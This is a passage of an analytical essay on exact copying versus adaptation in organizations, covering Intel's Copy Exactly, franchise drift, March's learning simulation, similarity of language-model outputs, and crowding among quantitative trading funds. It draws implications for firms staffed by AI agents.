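Intel applied the same idea to chip factories. Craig Barrett, who ran its manufacturing and later chaired the company, described the change in Stanford eCorner's *Copy Exactly* (2009). In the 1980s Intel had about half a dozen large plants that nominally used the same technology but had different equipment and recipes (the settings for each step of production). Moving a product from one plant to another was nearly impossible. Barrett called in 21 senior managers and told them that every plant would now be the same. When one asked whether they would get to vote, Barrett said yes, but that he had 22 votes. Afterwards the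 plants used the same equipment and recipes, and even the same floor tiles and paint.

Copying even the paint can make sense because chips are sensitive to things nobody thinks of measuring. The length of a cooling hose once had a catastrophic effect on production. Close copying also helped Intel's engineers trace faults. When they found a subtle fault in the metal lines on one generation of chips, they had only a few differences between plants to check, and within a week they traced it to a typing error in a recipe.

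Terwiesch and Xu (2004), in *The Copy-Exactly Ramp-Up Strategy*, built a mathematical model of when this pays. A plant can learn to run its present recipe better, or it can change the recipe. Changing it lowers the cost of each chip in the long run but makes some of what the staff have learned obsolete. In simplified form:

K = K₀ + a × L − b × C

K is the plant's knowledge of its current recipe, and K₀ is its knowledge at the start. L is the total learning effort, and C is the total change to the recipe. The constant a measures how fast the plant learns, and b measures how disruptive each change is. The yield, the proportion of chips good enough to sell, rises with K, but more slowly as K grows.

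Under the last assumption, early changes lower yield more than later ones. Suppose the same amount of learning raises the yield from 30% to 50% in a new plant and from 90% to 92% in an experienced one. A change that erases that learning lowers yield by 20 points in the new plant and by two in the experienced one. Terwiesch and Xu show that delaying changes can be best even when the changes are free. Freezing the recipe is worthwhile when the plant starts with little process knowledge, when learning is hard, and when the product will sell for only a short time and demand for it rises steeply.

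They also compare two generations of Intel chips. In the last generation before the new method, yields fell when production moved from the development plant to the factory. In a later generation that used the method, the factory's yields continued along the development plant's curve. This evidence is only suggestive because other things also changed between the two generations. The Intel Foundation paid for part of the research.

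The method had drawbacks. Barrett said it drove many of his people nuts, because they thought they should be free to adjust their own plant. Intel also had to equip new factories with the same machines it had used to develop the process, and a marketing director at one equipment maker said Intel used some of the oldest equipment in the business. Most rivals knew about the method and declined to adopt it. Intel still allowed improvements, but an engineer with a good idea had to get it approved and introduced at all the plants together.

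### Checking old outlets while opening new ones

An outlet that starts as a faithful copy can drift, as the forgetful depots did. *Dual Demands, Attention, and Organizational Learning*, a later study in *Organization Science*, covers 2,444 outlets of what appears to be the same American chain. The company started in 1980, worked out its routines over several years and left them unchanged throughout the 1990s, much as Winter and Szulanski describe. New owners took a two-week course and signed a ten-year contract to offer 13 required products and services. The company could seldom enforce the contract in court, so it relied on 72 area units, independent businesses that earned a share of the fees and royalties. These units signed up new owners and visited existing outlets to check on them.

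The researchers suspected that the first job would crowd out the second. They counted how many of the 13 required items each outlet was missing each month, and the average was just under one. They compared each outlet with itself at other times, adjusting for its sales, its competitors and other local conditions. When an area unit opened more outlets, its existing ones left out more required items. The effect is statistically clear but small. Ten extra openings in a month went with about 0.05 more missing items per outlet, and the average was less than one opening a month. Growth therefore explains only a little of the drift at this chain, and most of it probably came from owners making their own choices.

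The effect was weaker where the area unit had already seen outlets close after neglecting the routines. It was also weaker where the unit had opened outlets at an uneven pace, which the researchers think taught it more. Some evidence suggests the effect was weaker for older outlets too. Missing items seem to have reduced sales, which were 5.5% lower on average at outlets that lacked at least one item, but part of that gap may exist because shops with falling sales drop product lines.

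### What changes when agents do the work

The chain paid for a training course and a network of inspectors, and gave up a share of its royalties, to keep its shops consistent. It could save much of that expense if AI agents did each shop's ordering, bookkeeping and customer messages. The agents would need no training course, and a program could compare every shop's files with the originals each night. Checking 2,500 shops would then take little more attention than checking 25, and opening new shops would no longer take attention away from existing ones.

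These savings apply only to the work the agents do. Someone still has to choose the site, clean the shop and repair the copiers. The owner is also still a person with money at stake, and an owner who is sure the town wants greeting cards will tell the agent to order them unless the chain has locked its settings. Without locked settings, the contract would matter as much as before, though breaches would be easier to spot. Shops with identical files may also get different results, because their agents deal with different customers. A chain would need to check how its agents treat customers as well as what is in their files, just as Intel measured finished chips as well as machine settings.

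A firm with AI staff faces Intel's problem with equipment whenever a better model comes out. Prompts that the firm has adjusted to one model over many months may suit the next one less well, so switching destroys some knowledge, as changing the recipe does in a chip factory. But the firm can test the new model on last month's orders before using it with customers. A chip maker can't test a change as cheaply, so the firm should find it worth switching sooner than a factory would in Terwiesch and Xu's model.

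### When adaptation wins

In Jensen's study, the advantage of copying faded after eight years, and from then on adapting to the local market mattered more. The person building the Canadian network thought the American plan was wrong for his country, but he copied it exactly for four years, until he felt he knew why it worked, and then adapted it. His network became the company's second largest. His Austrian counterpart changed the plan at the start by recruiting better-educated shop owners, who wanted higher returns than the business could give them, and growth slowed. Jensen chose these two cases, but they fit the general result.

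A firm can't always wait for years of experience before adapting an outlet. A factory in Europe has to run on European mains voltage, and Intel allowed for that. Shampoo makers in India sell smaller packs because customers want to spend less at a time. In such cases the firm knows which feature to change and why, so it doesn't risk changing parts it doesn't understand. Friesl and Larty report evidence that local adaptation is necessary to compete in some markets, but also that each change makes later transfers harder because the outlet no longer resembles the original. Adaptation is also preferable when the template is poor or out of date, and in models of organizational learning, imperfect copying can help a firm discover something better.

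AI staff also make adaptation cheaper. A chain could change one instruction in 50 randomly chosen shops and keep the rest on the template. If those 50 did better than the rest, the instruction would be the likely cause, and the chain could copy it to all the others that evening. It would have to judge such trials by sales or profits, because closures are too rare to be useful.

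## March's simulation of copying and discovery

Close copying helps outlets survive when the template is good, but a chain whose outlets are all alike is unlikely to find a better one. James March, an organizational theorist at Stanford, argued in *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning* (1991) that organizations tend to drift towards exploitation because its rewards come sooner and more reliably than exploration's. He also built a small computer simulation in which an organization stops discovering things because its members learn from it too quickly.

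### The rules of the model

March's organization faces a reality of 30 facts, each of which is +1 or −1 at random. We could think of each fact as the right answer to a yes-or-no question, such as whether lorries should load in the evening. Each of 50 individuals starts with a belief about every fact. Each belief is equally likely to be +1, −1 or 0 (no opinion), so the average individual starts with ten facts right. The organization also has a code, meaning the beliefs built into its rules and customs, which starts at 0 on every fact.

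In each round, an individual who disagrees with a belief in the code adopts that belief with probability p₁.

The code learns only from individuals who have more facts right than it does. If most of them disagree with the code about a fact, the code switches to their view with probability

1 − (1 − p₂)ᵏ

Here p₂ is how readily the code learns, and k is the number of these better-informed individuals who disagree with the code minus the number who agree. If p₂ is 0.5 and k is 3, the code has an 87.5% chance of switching.

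No one in the model tests individual beliefs against reality. The code copies from the people who do better overall, without information about which of their beliefs are responsible, so it copies their mistakes too. Managers who copy a successful depot face the same causal ambiguity. Eventually everyone's beliefs match the code, whether right or wrong, and learning stops.

### Three individuals and five beliefs

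A smaller version with five facts can be worked by hand. Suppose reality is +1 on all five, so every minus is a mistake. The code always adopts the majority belief of the individuals who know more than it does (p₂ = 1). In each round, the individuals learn first, then the code.

| | Fact 1 | Fact 2 | Fact 3 | Fact 4 | Fact 5 | Number right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | + | + | + | + | − | 4 |
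| Ben | + | − | − | − | − | 1 |
| Carl | − | + | + | − | + | 3 |
| Code after round 1 | + | + | + | − | − | 3 |

In round 1 the code is blank, so the three individuals learn nothing from it. All three hold more correct beliefs than the code, so it takes their majority view of each fact and gets three right.

If copying is instant (p₁ = 1), everybody adopts the code's beliefs in round 2. The average number of right beliefs rises from 2.7 to 3, but only Ana was right about fact 4 and only Carl about fact 5, and both give up those beliefs. Nobody knows more than the code any longer, so the organization will always be wrong about facts 4 and 5.

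Now suppose p₁ is 0.1. The individuals disagree with the code in five places, so there is a 59% chance (0.9⁵) that nobody changes a belief in round 2. In that case Ana still has four facts right against the code's three, and the code learns fact 4 from her. It may later learn fact 5 from Carl, who will have all five right if he picks up the code's correct beliefs about facts 1 and 4 before its mistake about fact 5. The chance of this is just under one in three.

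### Slow learners and newcomers

March ran his full simulation 80 times for each setting and got the same result. Organizations whose members learned slowly from the code took longer to agree but ended up knowing more. The best results by far came when members learned slowly and the code learned fast.

A mixture of fast learners (p₁ = 0.9) and slow ones (p₁ = 0.1) also ended up knowing more than a group whose members all learned at the mixture's average rate. The slow learners contributed most of the improvement, but the fast learners got most of the benefit before everyone agreed. March noted that individuals therefore have no obvious reason to learn slowly, even though the organization needs some who do.

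Staff turnover can also improve what an organization learns. March gave each member some probability of leaving in every round and being replaced by a newcomer with random beliefs. Moderate turnover made the code more accurate after 20 rounds when members learned it quickly, but less accurate when they learned it slowly. Newcomers knew less on average than the people they replaced, but their knowledge was less likely to be in the code already. March noted that hiring people who already think like the organization would lose much of this benefit.

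Turnover matters more when reality changes. In another run, each fact had a 2% chance of flipping in every round. Without turnover, the code's knowledge rose and then fell to the level of chance, because people who all agree can't notice that reality has changed. With 10% turnover per round, the code's knowledge stayed at a moderate level.

In March's second model, organizations compete with each other. Raising average performance helps a firm beat a single rival, but more variable results also help when it has to beat many. Suppose firms' results follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The best of 100 such firms typically scores about 2.5, and any one of them has a 0.6% chance of scoring that high. A firm with a slightly lower mean of −0.1 and a standard deviation of 1.2 has a 1.5% chance. Methods that make every worker perform alike can therefore raise a firm's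 average but lower its chance of coming first.

### Why imperfect imitation can beat perfect imitation

The same logic applies when firms copy one another. Posen, Lee and Yi (2013), in *The power of imperfect imitation*, simulated firms that could only partly copy the market leader. These firms did better than perfect imitators would have, and occasionally one overtook the leader.

A firm that copies everything the leader does also copies its mistakes, so it can match the leader but not pass it. A firm that copies only some of the leader's practices keeps some of its own, and occasionally the mixture has the leader's strengths without one of its weaknesses. Carl would get ahead of the code this way. *Partial copying and the role of diversity in social learning performance* (Campbell, Izquierdo and Goldstone, 2022) finds that the advantage of partial copying holds for problems of varying difficulty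 and for different patterns of contact between the people copying. It attributes the advantage to the diversity that partial copying preserves, and finds that a moderate amount of diversity is best.

Partial copying is risky for the individual firm. If a practice works only in combination with four others, copying three of the five may be worse than copying none. *Revisiting the imitation assumption* argues that imitation may widen performance differences between firms, whereas most strategy research assumes it narrows them.

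It also matters whom a firm copies. Posen, Yi and Lee (2019), in *A contingency perspective on imitation strategies*, simulated 200 firms in 20 groups. Each firm had 100 practices in bundles of five, and a bundle improved performance only if all five practices were right. In some industries, firms copied about 30% of the practices of the best firm they could see in each round. In others, firms used benchmarking, meaning they adopted the practices most common among better performers. Benchmarking usually did worse when all the groups faced the same conditions, because good practices used by only a minority of successful firms tended to die out.

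Benchmarking did better only when the groups were partly separate, with between 2% and 27% of the links between firms redrawn at random, mostly across group boundaries. Each group then settled on somewhat different practices and could recover good ones it had lost by copying its neighbours. With fewer redrawn links, the groups couldn't learn from one another, and with more, they all became alike.

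### Staff who learn at once and never leave

In March's terms, a firm staffed by copies of one AI agent has p₁ = 1 and no turnover, and it lacks the variety that March's organizations start with. Fifty copies of one of his individuals would have the same ten facts right, the code would learn those ten, and the firm would never learn any others. A real AI model starts with far more knowledge, but identical copies still can't correct one another.

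AI agents have one advantage over March's individuals because they can learn from results. An agent that tries a new way of answering complaints may find that it works and store the lesson. But if the firm shares every lesson with every agent on the same day, the first plausible lesson replaces whatever the other agents would have found. Instant sharing is good for facts, such as the service credit promised to Dovewood Analytics, but riskier for judgements about what works, since one agent's success may be luck.

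Firms with AI staff get something like turnover when a developer releases a new model. But if a firm switches every agent to the new model at once, the newcomers all arrive with the same beliefs and have no old staff to learn from. Keeping the old model in a tenth of the jobs for a while would be closer to the moderate turnover that helped in March's simulation.

### How alike the answers of language models are

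A firm can also make its agents differ on purpose. The easiest way is sampling, in which a language model chooses each next word at random from the likely candidates, so the same question can get different answers. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) tested how different these answers are. They gave 25 models 100 open-ended requests, such as writing a metaphor about time, and collected 50 answers from each model to each request. They used a separate program to turn every answer into a vector, a list of numbers representing its meaning, and compared the vectors by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and about 0 for unrelated ones.

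In 79% of cases, the average similarity among one model's answers to the same request was above 0.8. Answers from different models were also similar, with the average for each pair of models ranging from 0.71 to 0.82. Most of the metaphors compared time to a river, and two of Alibaba's Qwen models wrote the same motto for a self-help page, word for word.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that a similarity score of 0.8 is weaker evidence of sameness than it seems. Answers to different requests score about 0.11, but two answers to the same request score about 0.7 even when they express quite different ideas, because they share a topic and a style. Between 20% and 32% of such pairs score above 0.8. Pairs in the original study did so two to three times as often, so some real sameness remains. The critics also note that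 nobody has measured how alike people's answers to these requests would be. People may repeat each other too, since they have compared time to a river since Heraclitus.

Their own data still show a lot of concentration. They asked 15 newer models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI for metaphors about time, and 80.5% of the 750 answers used a river. They also tried rewording requests, for example by telling the model it was a poet known for startling images. On average over 12 topics, the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% of the answers they could classify. The effective number of distinct ideas (a count that gives rare ideas less weight) rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be due to chance. Rewording the prompt therefore seems to change the wording of the answers more reliably than the ideas.

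Shared errors matter more than shared metaphors to a firm that wants to catch mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. In a set of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when different companies had built them. Some of this agreement may come from questions whose official answer is wrong, since good models would agree on the true answer and be marked wrong. If the rest is real, mixing models will help less as models improve.

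Those percentages leave out the cases in which only one model is wrong, which a second model can catch. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) includes them in its measure, which divides the number of cases in which both models give the same wrong answer by the number in which at least one is wrong. Suppose two models each get 20 questions wrong, ten of them in common, and give the same wrong answer to six of those ten. Kim's measure gives 60%, and the newer one gives 20% (six out of 30). The models' answers differ on the other 24 questions, so comparing them would raise a doubt about each of those.

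Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, reports a stronger resemblance between models in forecasting. GPT-4o, a Claude Sonnet model and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all now old, gave probabilities for 568 questions about future events, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. Spiro puts the usual figure for human forecasters at 0.1 to 0.3. At 0.77, averaging three forecasts removes only about 15% of the error variance, compared with two thirds if the errors were independent. But the measure probably overstates the resemblance, because Spiro defines the error as the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for all three models. A forecaster who always said 50% and another who always said 60% would have perfectly correlated errors without having any opinion in common.

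### Variety under individual and group selection

Even if a firm can create variety, selection may remove it. In *Group Selection as a Safeguard Against AI Substitution*, Zhong, Eisenmann and colleagues (2026) simulated a population with two kinds of AI users. Complement users ask AI for suggestions but do most of the work themselves, while substitute users let it produce most of the output.

In each round, everyone tries to learn from the most skilled person they can find. Learners usually fall short by an amount α, but their results vary with a spread β, so a few surpass the person they copied. AI reduces both the shortfall and the spread, and substitution reduces them more. For N learners, the model implies:

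average learner = best person − α + 0.58 × β

best learner = best person − α + β × (ln N + 0.58)

With 1,000 learners, the last bracket is about 7.5, so the spread has little effect on the average learner but a large effect on the best one, whom the next round will copy. The table uses illustrative starting values of α = 5 and β = 1, and reductions from one of Zhong and colleagues' runs.

| Use of AI | α | β | Average learner, compared with the person copied | Best of 1,000 learners, compared with the person copied |
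|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 1 | −4.4 | +2.5 |
| Complement | 4 | 0.95 | −3.5 | +3.1 |
| Substitute | 2.5 | 0.5 | −2.2 | +1.2 |

Substitute users do best on average in any one round, but a population made up of them improves most slowly. In one run, complement users overtook them after 18 rounds. People in the model tend to adopt the habits of whoever is more skilled. When everyone could learn from everyone else, substitution became the dominant habit, because its users could copy others' discoveries and still do better on average.

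The result changed when Zhong and colleagues divided 1,000 people into three groups and made 85% of contacts fall within a person's own group. Complement use then won, because the group that used it pulled ahead before substitution could spread into it. In a wider set of runs with other settings, complement use spread only when more than about 90% of contacts stayed inside the group.

This model assumes the effects of AI and describes people who use it, so it can't predict how a firm of AI agents would develop. But a manager who always picks the configuration with the best average result last month would act much like the people in the undivided population and would tend to remove the variety that later improvements depend on. Speed could make up for some of the loss, which Zhong and colleagues mention but did not model. By the table's numbers, the substitute users would need about two and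 a half times as many rounds a year to keep pace with the complement users.

### Adding variety on purpose

March's simulation produced the best results when the organizational code learned quickly from its members and the members learned slowly from the code. This combination is easier to arrange with AI staff. A person who learns the company's methods slowly may lose a promotion over it, but a firm can slow learning among its agents by leaving some of them out of an update.

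Suppose a firm has 1,000 agents. It could run 900 on its best configuration and split the other 100 into ten groups, each with a different prompt, model or set of stored lessons. If the variants do 5% worse on average, the experiment lowers output by 0.5%. If one of them is 3% better and the firm copies it to all the agents, output rises by about 3% from then on.

The groups should not share lessons until the trial ends, because a group that copies the early leader stops testing a different method. The trial also has to last long enough for the firm to tell a better method from a lucky one. After that, the firm can copy the winner exactly, since slow copying is useful only while it is still finding out what works.

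*Knowledge Activation* (2026), a paper on files of written procedures for software agents, warns that a firm with a procedure for everything may become very efficient at second-rate methods. It suggests giving agents more freedom where mistakes do little harm, and letting teams add procedures from their own experience. Agents also fall back on their general reasoning where no procedure exists, so a firm can keep some exploration going by leaving some tasks without one.

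The similarity measurements suggest that ten groups with different prompts may produce far fewer than ten different ideas. Groups that serve different customers and keep separate memories might diverge more, though none of these studies tested that. If all ten run on the same model, a mistake the model learned in training may appear in every group, so comparing the groups wouldn't reveal it.

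## Quantitative trading firms, whose strategies can be copied as code

Quantitative trading firms could copy their best methods exactly long before anyone had AI agents, because those methods are computer programs. Researchers at these firms look for patterns in past prices, company accounts or news that help predict which shares will do well. They turn each pattern into a strategy, a program that chooses the trades. Many of these firms run long/short funds, which buy shares they expect to do well (long positions) and sell borrowed shares they expect to do badly, hoping to buy them back for less (short positions). A fund with equal amounts on both sides is market-neutral, because a general rise or fall in share prices should make little difference to its profit.

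A strategy can be very short. Khandani and Lo (2007), in *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?*, experiment with one that dates from 1990:

weight of share i = −(1/N) × (Rᵢ − Rₘ)

N is the number of shares, Rᵢ is yesterday's return on share i, and Rₘ is yesterday's average return. The minus sign means the fund buys yesterday's losers and shorts yesterday's winners, betting that investors overreacted. If four shares returned 2%, 1%, 0% and −3%, the average is zero and the weights are −0.5%, −0.25%, 0 and 0.75%. For every $75 the fund puts into the fourth share, it shorts $50 of the first and $25 of the second.

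Whoever has the code for a trading strategy has the strategy. A firm can apply it to twice as much money by changing one number, without training anyone, and a second trading desk can run identical code the same afternoon. Copying within the firm is practically perfect, so the transmission term of the Price equation is close to zero, but no firm's strategy has taken over the market.

### Why a strategy runs out of room

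Depots that load in the evening do little harm to one another, at least until the evening roads fill up, but a trading strategy reduces its own profit much sooner. The more of an underpriced share a fund buys, the more it pushes up the price. A strategy's capacity is the amount of money it can handle before this effect uses up the profit.

A simple model shows what copying does to profits:

r = g − c × M

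Suppose a strategy's yearly return is r = g − cM, where M is all the money that follows the strategy, in any firm, g is the return on the first dollar, and c is the amount by which each further dollar lowers the return. If g is 20% and the return reaches zero when M reaches $1 billion, a firm that is alone in using the strategy earns the most by investing $500 million, which returns 10%, or $50 million a year. Investing $600 million would return 8%, or $48 million.

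If rivals get the code and each firm invests the amount that earns it the most given what the others invest, the return falls to g / (n + 1), where n is the number of firms.

| Firms with the strategy | Total money invested | Return | Yearly profit per firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $500 million | 10% | $50 million |
| 2 | $667 million | 6.7% | $22 million |
| 4 | $800 million | 4% | $8 million |
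| 9 | $900 million | 2% | $2 million |

Unlike the depot practice, which was worth 10% extra growth a year however many depots had it, a trading strategy loses some of its advantage with every copy, so selection in its favour weakens as it spreads. The numbers here are invented and real price effects are rarely linear, but the advantage would very likely still shrink.

### What happens after publication

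Rivals can learn a strategy by reading about it. Finance professors publish traits that have predicted share returns, such as a low price relative to a company's assets, and any fund can turn them into code. McLean and Pontiff (2016), in *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, tracked 97 of these predictors through the years the original researchers studied, the years between the end of their data and publication, and the years after publication.

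McLean and Pontiff found that returns on published trading strategies were 26% lower between the end of the original data and publication, and 58% lower after publication. A strategy that earned 1% a month in the original data would therefore have earned about 0.74% a month before publication and 0.42% afterwards. The first drop probably comes mainly from chance, which often makes a pattern look stronger in the original data. They treat 26% as the most that chance can explain, and attribute the remaining 32 points to investors trading on the published work.

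That attribution is reasonable but not certain, because trading also became cheaper over the decades and some of these patterns might have faded without publicity. But other results point to copying. Returns fell most for the predictors that had looked most profitable, and less where the shares were risky or hard to trade, which is where copying a strategy costs the most. After publication, the strategies' returns also became more correlated with those of other published strategies, as one would expect if the same investors were trading all of them.

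Even with copying, about two fifths of the original return remained after publication, perhaps because it was too expensive or too risky to collect.

### Did language models wear out a strategy based on news?

Language models could speed up this decline by giving every fund the same capable tool for reading news. Aldridge and Krawciw (2026), in *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance*, present one strategy as a real case of this. They attribute it to crowding, where many investors hold similar positions because they use similar strategies.

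In *The Inefficient Pricing of News*, Didisheim, Kelly and colleagues (2026) used a language model to turn 6.7 million Reuters articles from 1996 to 2022 into vectors. They removed whatever they could have predicted from facts about the company and built a long/short portfolio from the rest. Its Sharpe ratio, the average return above that of a safe investment divided by how much returns vary, was 3.1, compared with 1.4 for the best of 132 well-known strategies over the same years. Measured over five years at a time, the portfolio's ratio fell from peaks near 4.5 to between 2.1 and 2.5 after 2018, when Google's BERT made modern language models widely available. Didisheim and colleagues write that this decline "likely" happened because language models helped fund managers use news.

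That explanation is a guess, because the paper has no data on which funds used language models, and its sample ends in 2022, just as ChatGPT came out. The researchers also judge from the strategy's cumulative returns that it does not appear to decay late in the sample. No fund could have run this exact strategy at the time, because the researchers tested it on past data with a model released later. With weaker models trained only on text from before each trade, the Sharpe ratio was 1.6.

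Lopez-Lira and Tang (2023), in *Can ChatGPT Forecast Stock Price Movements?*, asked OpenAI's models whether each headline about an American company was good or bad news for its shares. Buying on good news and shorting on bad produced a Sharpe ratio of 6.54 in the last quarter of 2021, 3.68 in 2022, 2.33 in 2023 and 1.22 in the first five months of 2024. They call the decline suggestive evidence that language models are making prices more accurate. But the largest fall came before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, and the first figure covers only three months, a very short time to measure a return.

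Copying the prompt would not have been enough to profit from it. The strategy made 0.34% a day before trading costs, and Lopez-Lira and Tang think only firms with very low costs, such as market makers, which quote prices to buyers and sellers all day, could have kept any of that. The easy gains seem to have disappeared by late 2026. Wang (2026), in *The Only Edge Was Memorized in Training*, tested trading agents built on five language models around earnings announcements and bad news, and none beat simple bets such as buying before every announcement.

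### Jane Street's suit against Millennium

Trading firms do not publish their best strategies, but employees who know them can leave for a competitor. In April 2024, Jane Street, a trading firm with more than 2,600 employees, sued the hedge fund group Millennium Management and two former Jane Street traders who had left in February and joined Millennium. Jane Street's *Amended Complaint* (2024) describes years of research into one market, which began in 2018 with a team that grew from five people to about 25. The research included deliberately expensive trades to check that a surprising pattern was real. According to Jane Street, within weeks of the traders' move, a new participant was placing orders that mirrored Jane Street's own.

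A court hearing later revealed that the strategy involved options (rights to buy or sell something at a fixed price) in India and had made Jane Street $1 billion in 2023 (Claims Journal, 2024). Jane Street said its profits from the strategy fell by half in March and that only a competitor using the same strategy could explain the drop.

The defendants disputed nearly all of this. Douglas Schadewald, one of the two traders, said the pair had made about $4 million for Millennium by mid-April and could not have cost Jane Street the $150 million it claimed, according to Bloomberg's *Ex-Jane Street Trader Pillories Claims He Stole Trade Secrets* (2024). Bloomberg Law's *Jane Street’s India Profits Complicate Fight With Millennium* (2024) reported that, according to defence lawyers, Jane Street's India options team had record results in the months after the two left. Either side's account is consistent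 with the model above, since a strategy can lose much of its return to a rival and still make record profits if the market is growing quickly.

The main dispute was whether the strategy was secret. The defence said that it rested on "textbook" principles. Jane Street replied that if the strategy were so well known, other Millennium traders would already have been using it. The judge refused to block the defendants from using the strategy while the case went on, and in December 2024 the parties settled on undisclosed terms before any court had decided whether the defendants copied it.

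Jane Street typically does not ask staff to sign non-compete agreements, which bar people from working for a rival for a time. It relies on confidentiality agreements instead, and it said this was its first suit against a former employee in 24 years. These agreements are a weak barrier because they let a trader take skills to a rival but not secrets, and the two are hard to separate in one person's head. Rivals who had never heard of the strategy also learned from the lawsuit which market to search and how much money was in it.

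A rival could not use better pay to hire away the AI agents that developed a firm's strategies, but the firm would still have to guard its files against theft.

### August 2007

When many firms hold similar positions, one firm's trouble can spread to the others. In the week of 6 August 2007, some of the most successful quantitative funds suffered losses that were practically impossible according to their models. Market-neutral funds lost heavily on Tuesday and Wednesday, although the wider stock market moved little. On Thursday American shares fell nearly 3% and most of these funds lost again, though their design should have protected them from a market fall. On Friday prices reversed and the funds recovered much of the loss. The press reported that some of the best-known funds had lost 5% to 30% so far that month.

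Khandani and Lo think the trouble began when one or more large market-neutral funds closed out their positions in a hurry. The seller was probably part of a bigger firm that was losing money on mortgage-related investments, and sold shares because they were easy to sell. To close out its positions, a long/short fund sells the shares it owns and buys back the ones it has shorted. Those trades lower the prices of shares that similar funds own and raise the prices of shares they have shorted, so those funds lose on both sides. Many funds then cut their positions to limit their risk, which moved prices further in the same directions.

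Borrowing turned a small price move into a large loss. Khandani and Lo ran the one-line strategy above through that week with positions worth about eight times the fund's own money, and it lost more than 27%. At that level of borrowing, a 3.4% loss on the positions is enough to lose the fund 27% of its own money.

As more money went into these strategies, competition had reduced their returns, and managers had borrowed more to keep paying investors what they had come to expect. A fund whose strategy earns half as much as it used to can restore its profit by doubling its positions, but it then loses twice as much from the same adverse price move. The test strategy showed no sign of stress in August 1998, during an earlier financial crisis.

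Khandani and Lo could not see any fund's positions and call their explanation tentative, but it fits the details well. The losses hit one kind of fund, came during a calm spell in the wider market, and partly reversed as soon as the selling stopped. In a later study of individual transactions (2011), they found evidence of a short burst of selling on 1 August and a longer one on the morning of 6 August. Market makers then pulled back from 8 August.

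The episode also weakened the link between a good strategy and a fund's survival. Losses were probably worst at funds whose portfolios most resembled the seller's, and funds that sold on Wednesday and Thursday missed part of Friday's recovery. Selection like this mostly favours funds that borrowed less or happened to own different shares, whatever the quality of their research.

### The losses of 2025 and 2026

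Quantitative funds have had two smaller setbacks recently, and experts disagree about whether crowding caused them.

| | August 2007 | June and July 2025 | Early summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 5% to 30% at some leading funds | 4.2% overall | About 3% overall |
| Pace | Four days, then a partial rebound | Small daily losses for nearly two months | A few weeks |
| Wider stock market | Mostly calm until the fourth day | American shares up about 8% | Sharp falls in AI-related shares |

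The best case for crowding in 2025 comes from MSCI's *Unraveling Summer 2025's Quant Fund Wobble* (2025). MSCI, which sells market data and risk models, found that heavily shorted shares rose strongly while shares in profitable companies lagged, roughly the opposite of what a typical quantitative fund needs. Heavily shorted shares that were also volatile rose by more than the sum of the two traits' separate effects.

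MSCI then measured the correlation among the shares that such funds favour or avoid, after removing the effects of the wider market. Shares tend to move together when many funds trade them at the same time. The correlation fell during the losses, which suggests that funds were closing similar positions. But MSCI had no data on the funds' holdings, and it sells tools for measuring crowding.

Acadian's *Misplaced Anxiety?* (2026) argues the opposite. Acadian, which manages quantitative funds and so has an interest in calming investors, reserves the word "crowding" for cases where similar funds hold so much that one fund's forced sale could set off others. Funds may also lose money together because they have all bet against fashionable shares that stay in fashion. By its measures, prices of the shares that quantitative funds favor were not unusually distorted, short sellers had borrowed no more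 of the available shares than in much of the period since 2008, and managers' results were as varied as ever. Funds today also tend to have more than one lender, and their investors can't withdraw money as quickly as in 2007. Acadian concedes that hedge funds' borrowing reached a record in 2025.

For 2025, Acadian's view seems a little more convincing because nobody has identified a forced seller, and a slow loss over two months looks unlike the sudden spiral of 2007. Both accounts can be partly right, since funds that lose steadily because of a fashion may start to close the same positions.

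The losses of 2026 came after Acadian's paper. Quantitative funds' gains for the year fell from 14.4% in late June to 10.8%, according to Hedgeweek, which relayed a Reuters report on a note by Goldman Sachs. The bank said most of the damage came from heavily owned positions. This supports the crowding explanation, but those positions were often AI-related shares, so it's hard to tell whether they fell because too many funds owned them or because investors changed their minds about AI.

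Funds that rely on human judgement lost money too, so computer code can't be the only cause. Goldman estimated that stock-picking funds fell 2.2% over the same period, a little less than the quantitative funds. Institutional Investor reported that an index of technology-focused hedge funds, most of which pick shares by hand, fell about 10% in July 2026, and that a basket of the most crowded shares fell 10.6%. Situational Awareness, a fund whose positions were chosen by people, had borrowed heavily to buy AI-related shares. Aldridge and Krawciw describe how it had to sell all its listed shares that month at a discount to another firm, Citadel. Its assets reportedly fell from about $45 billion to about $10 billion within weeks.

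### Selection for finding new strategies

If every strategy eventually stops making money, a firm's long-run profit depends on how many it finds and how long each one lasts. Suppose a firm finds one strategy a year, and each earns $50 million a year for three years before rivals copy it and the profit disappears. The firm then runs three strategies at a time and earns $150 million a year. If rivals need only three months to copy a strategy, the same research brings in $12.5 million a year, and the firm would have to find 12 strategies a year to earn $150 million again. Faster copying therefore makes a firm's survival depend less on any single strategy and more on its ability to find new ones.

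Knowing which odd results are worth an expensive test is much harder to copy than code, because that knowledge is largely tacit and held by teams like the one at Jane Street. AI research agents could change this by letting a firm copy its best researcher as easily as its best strategy. But rivals renting the same model would have much the same researcher and would probably find many of the same patterns. Kim and colleagues found that models often share their mistakes, which suggests that these rivals would also mistake some of the same false patterns for real ones.

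Firms may become more alike even without copying each other. Acadian gives the hypothetical example of one investor who knows exactly how mispriced every share is, among many others who make rough but unbiased guesses. That investor's portfolio could look a lot like the combined portfolio of the others, whose errors cancel out. Better research can therefore bring a firm closer to the crowd, since there are only so many mispriced shares to find.

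Aldridge and Krawciw tried to show how this raises risk with a small simulation of two trading agents:

rᵢ = μ + β × F + √(1 − β²) × εᵢ

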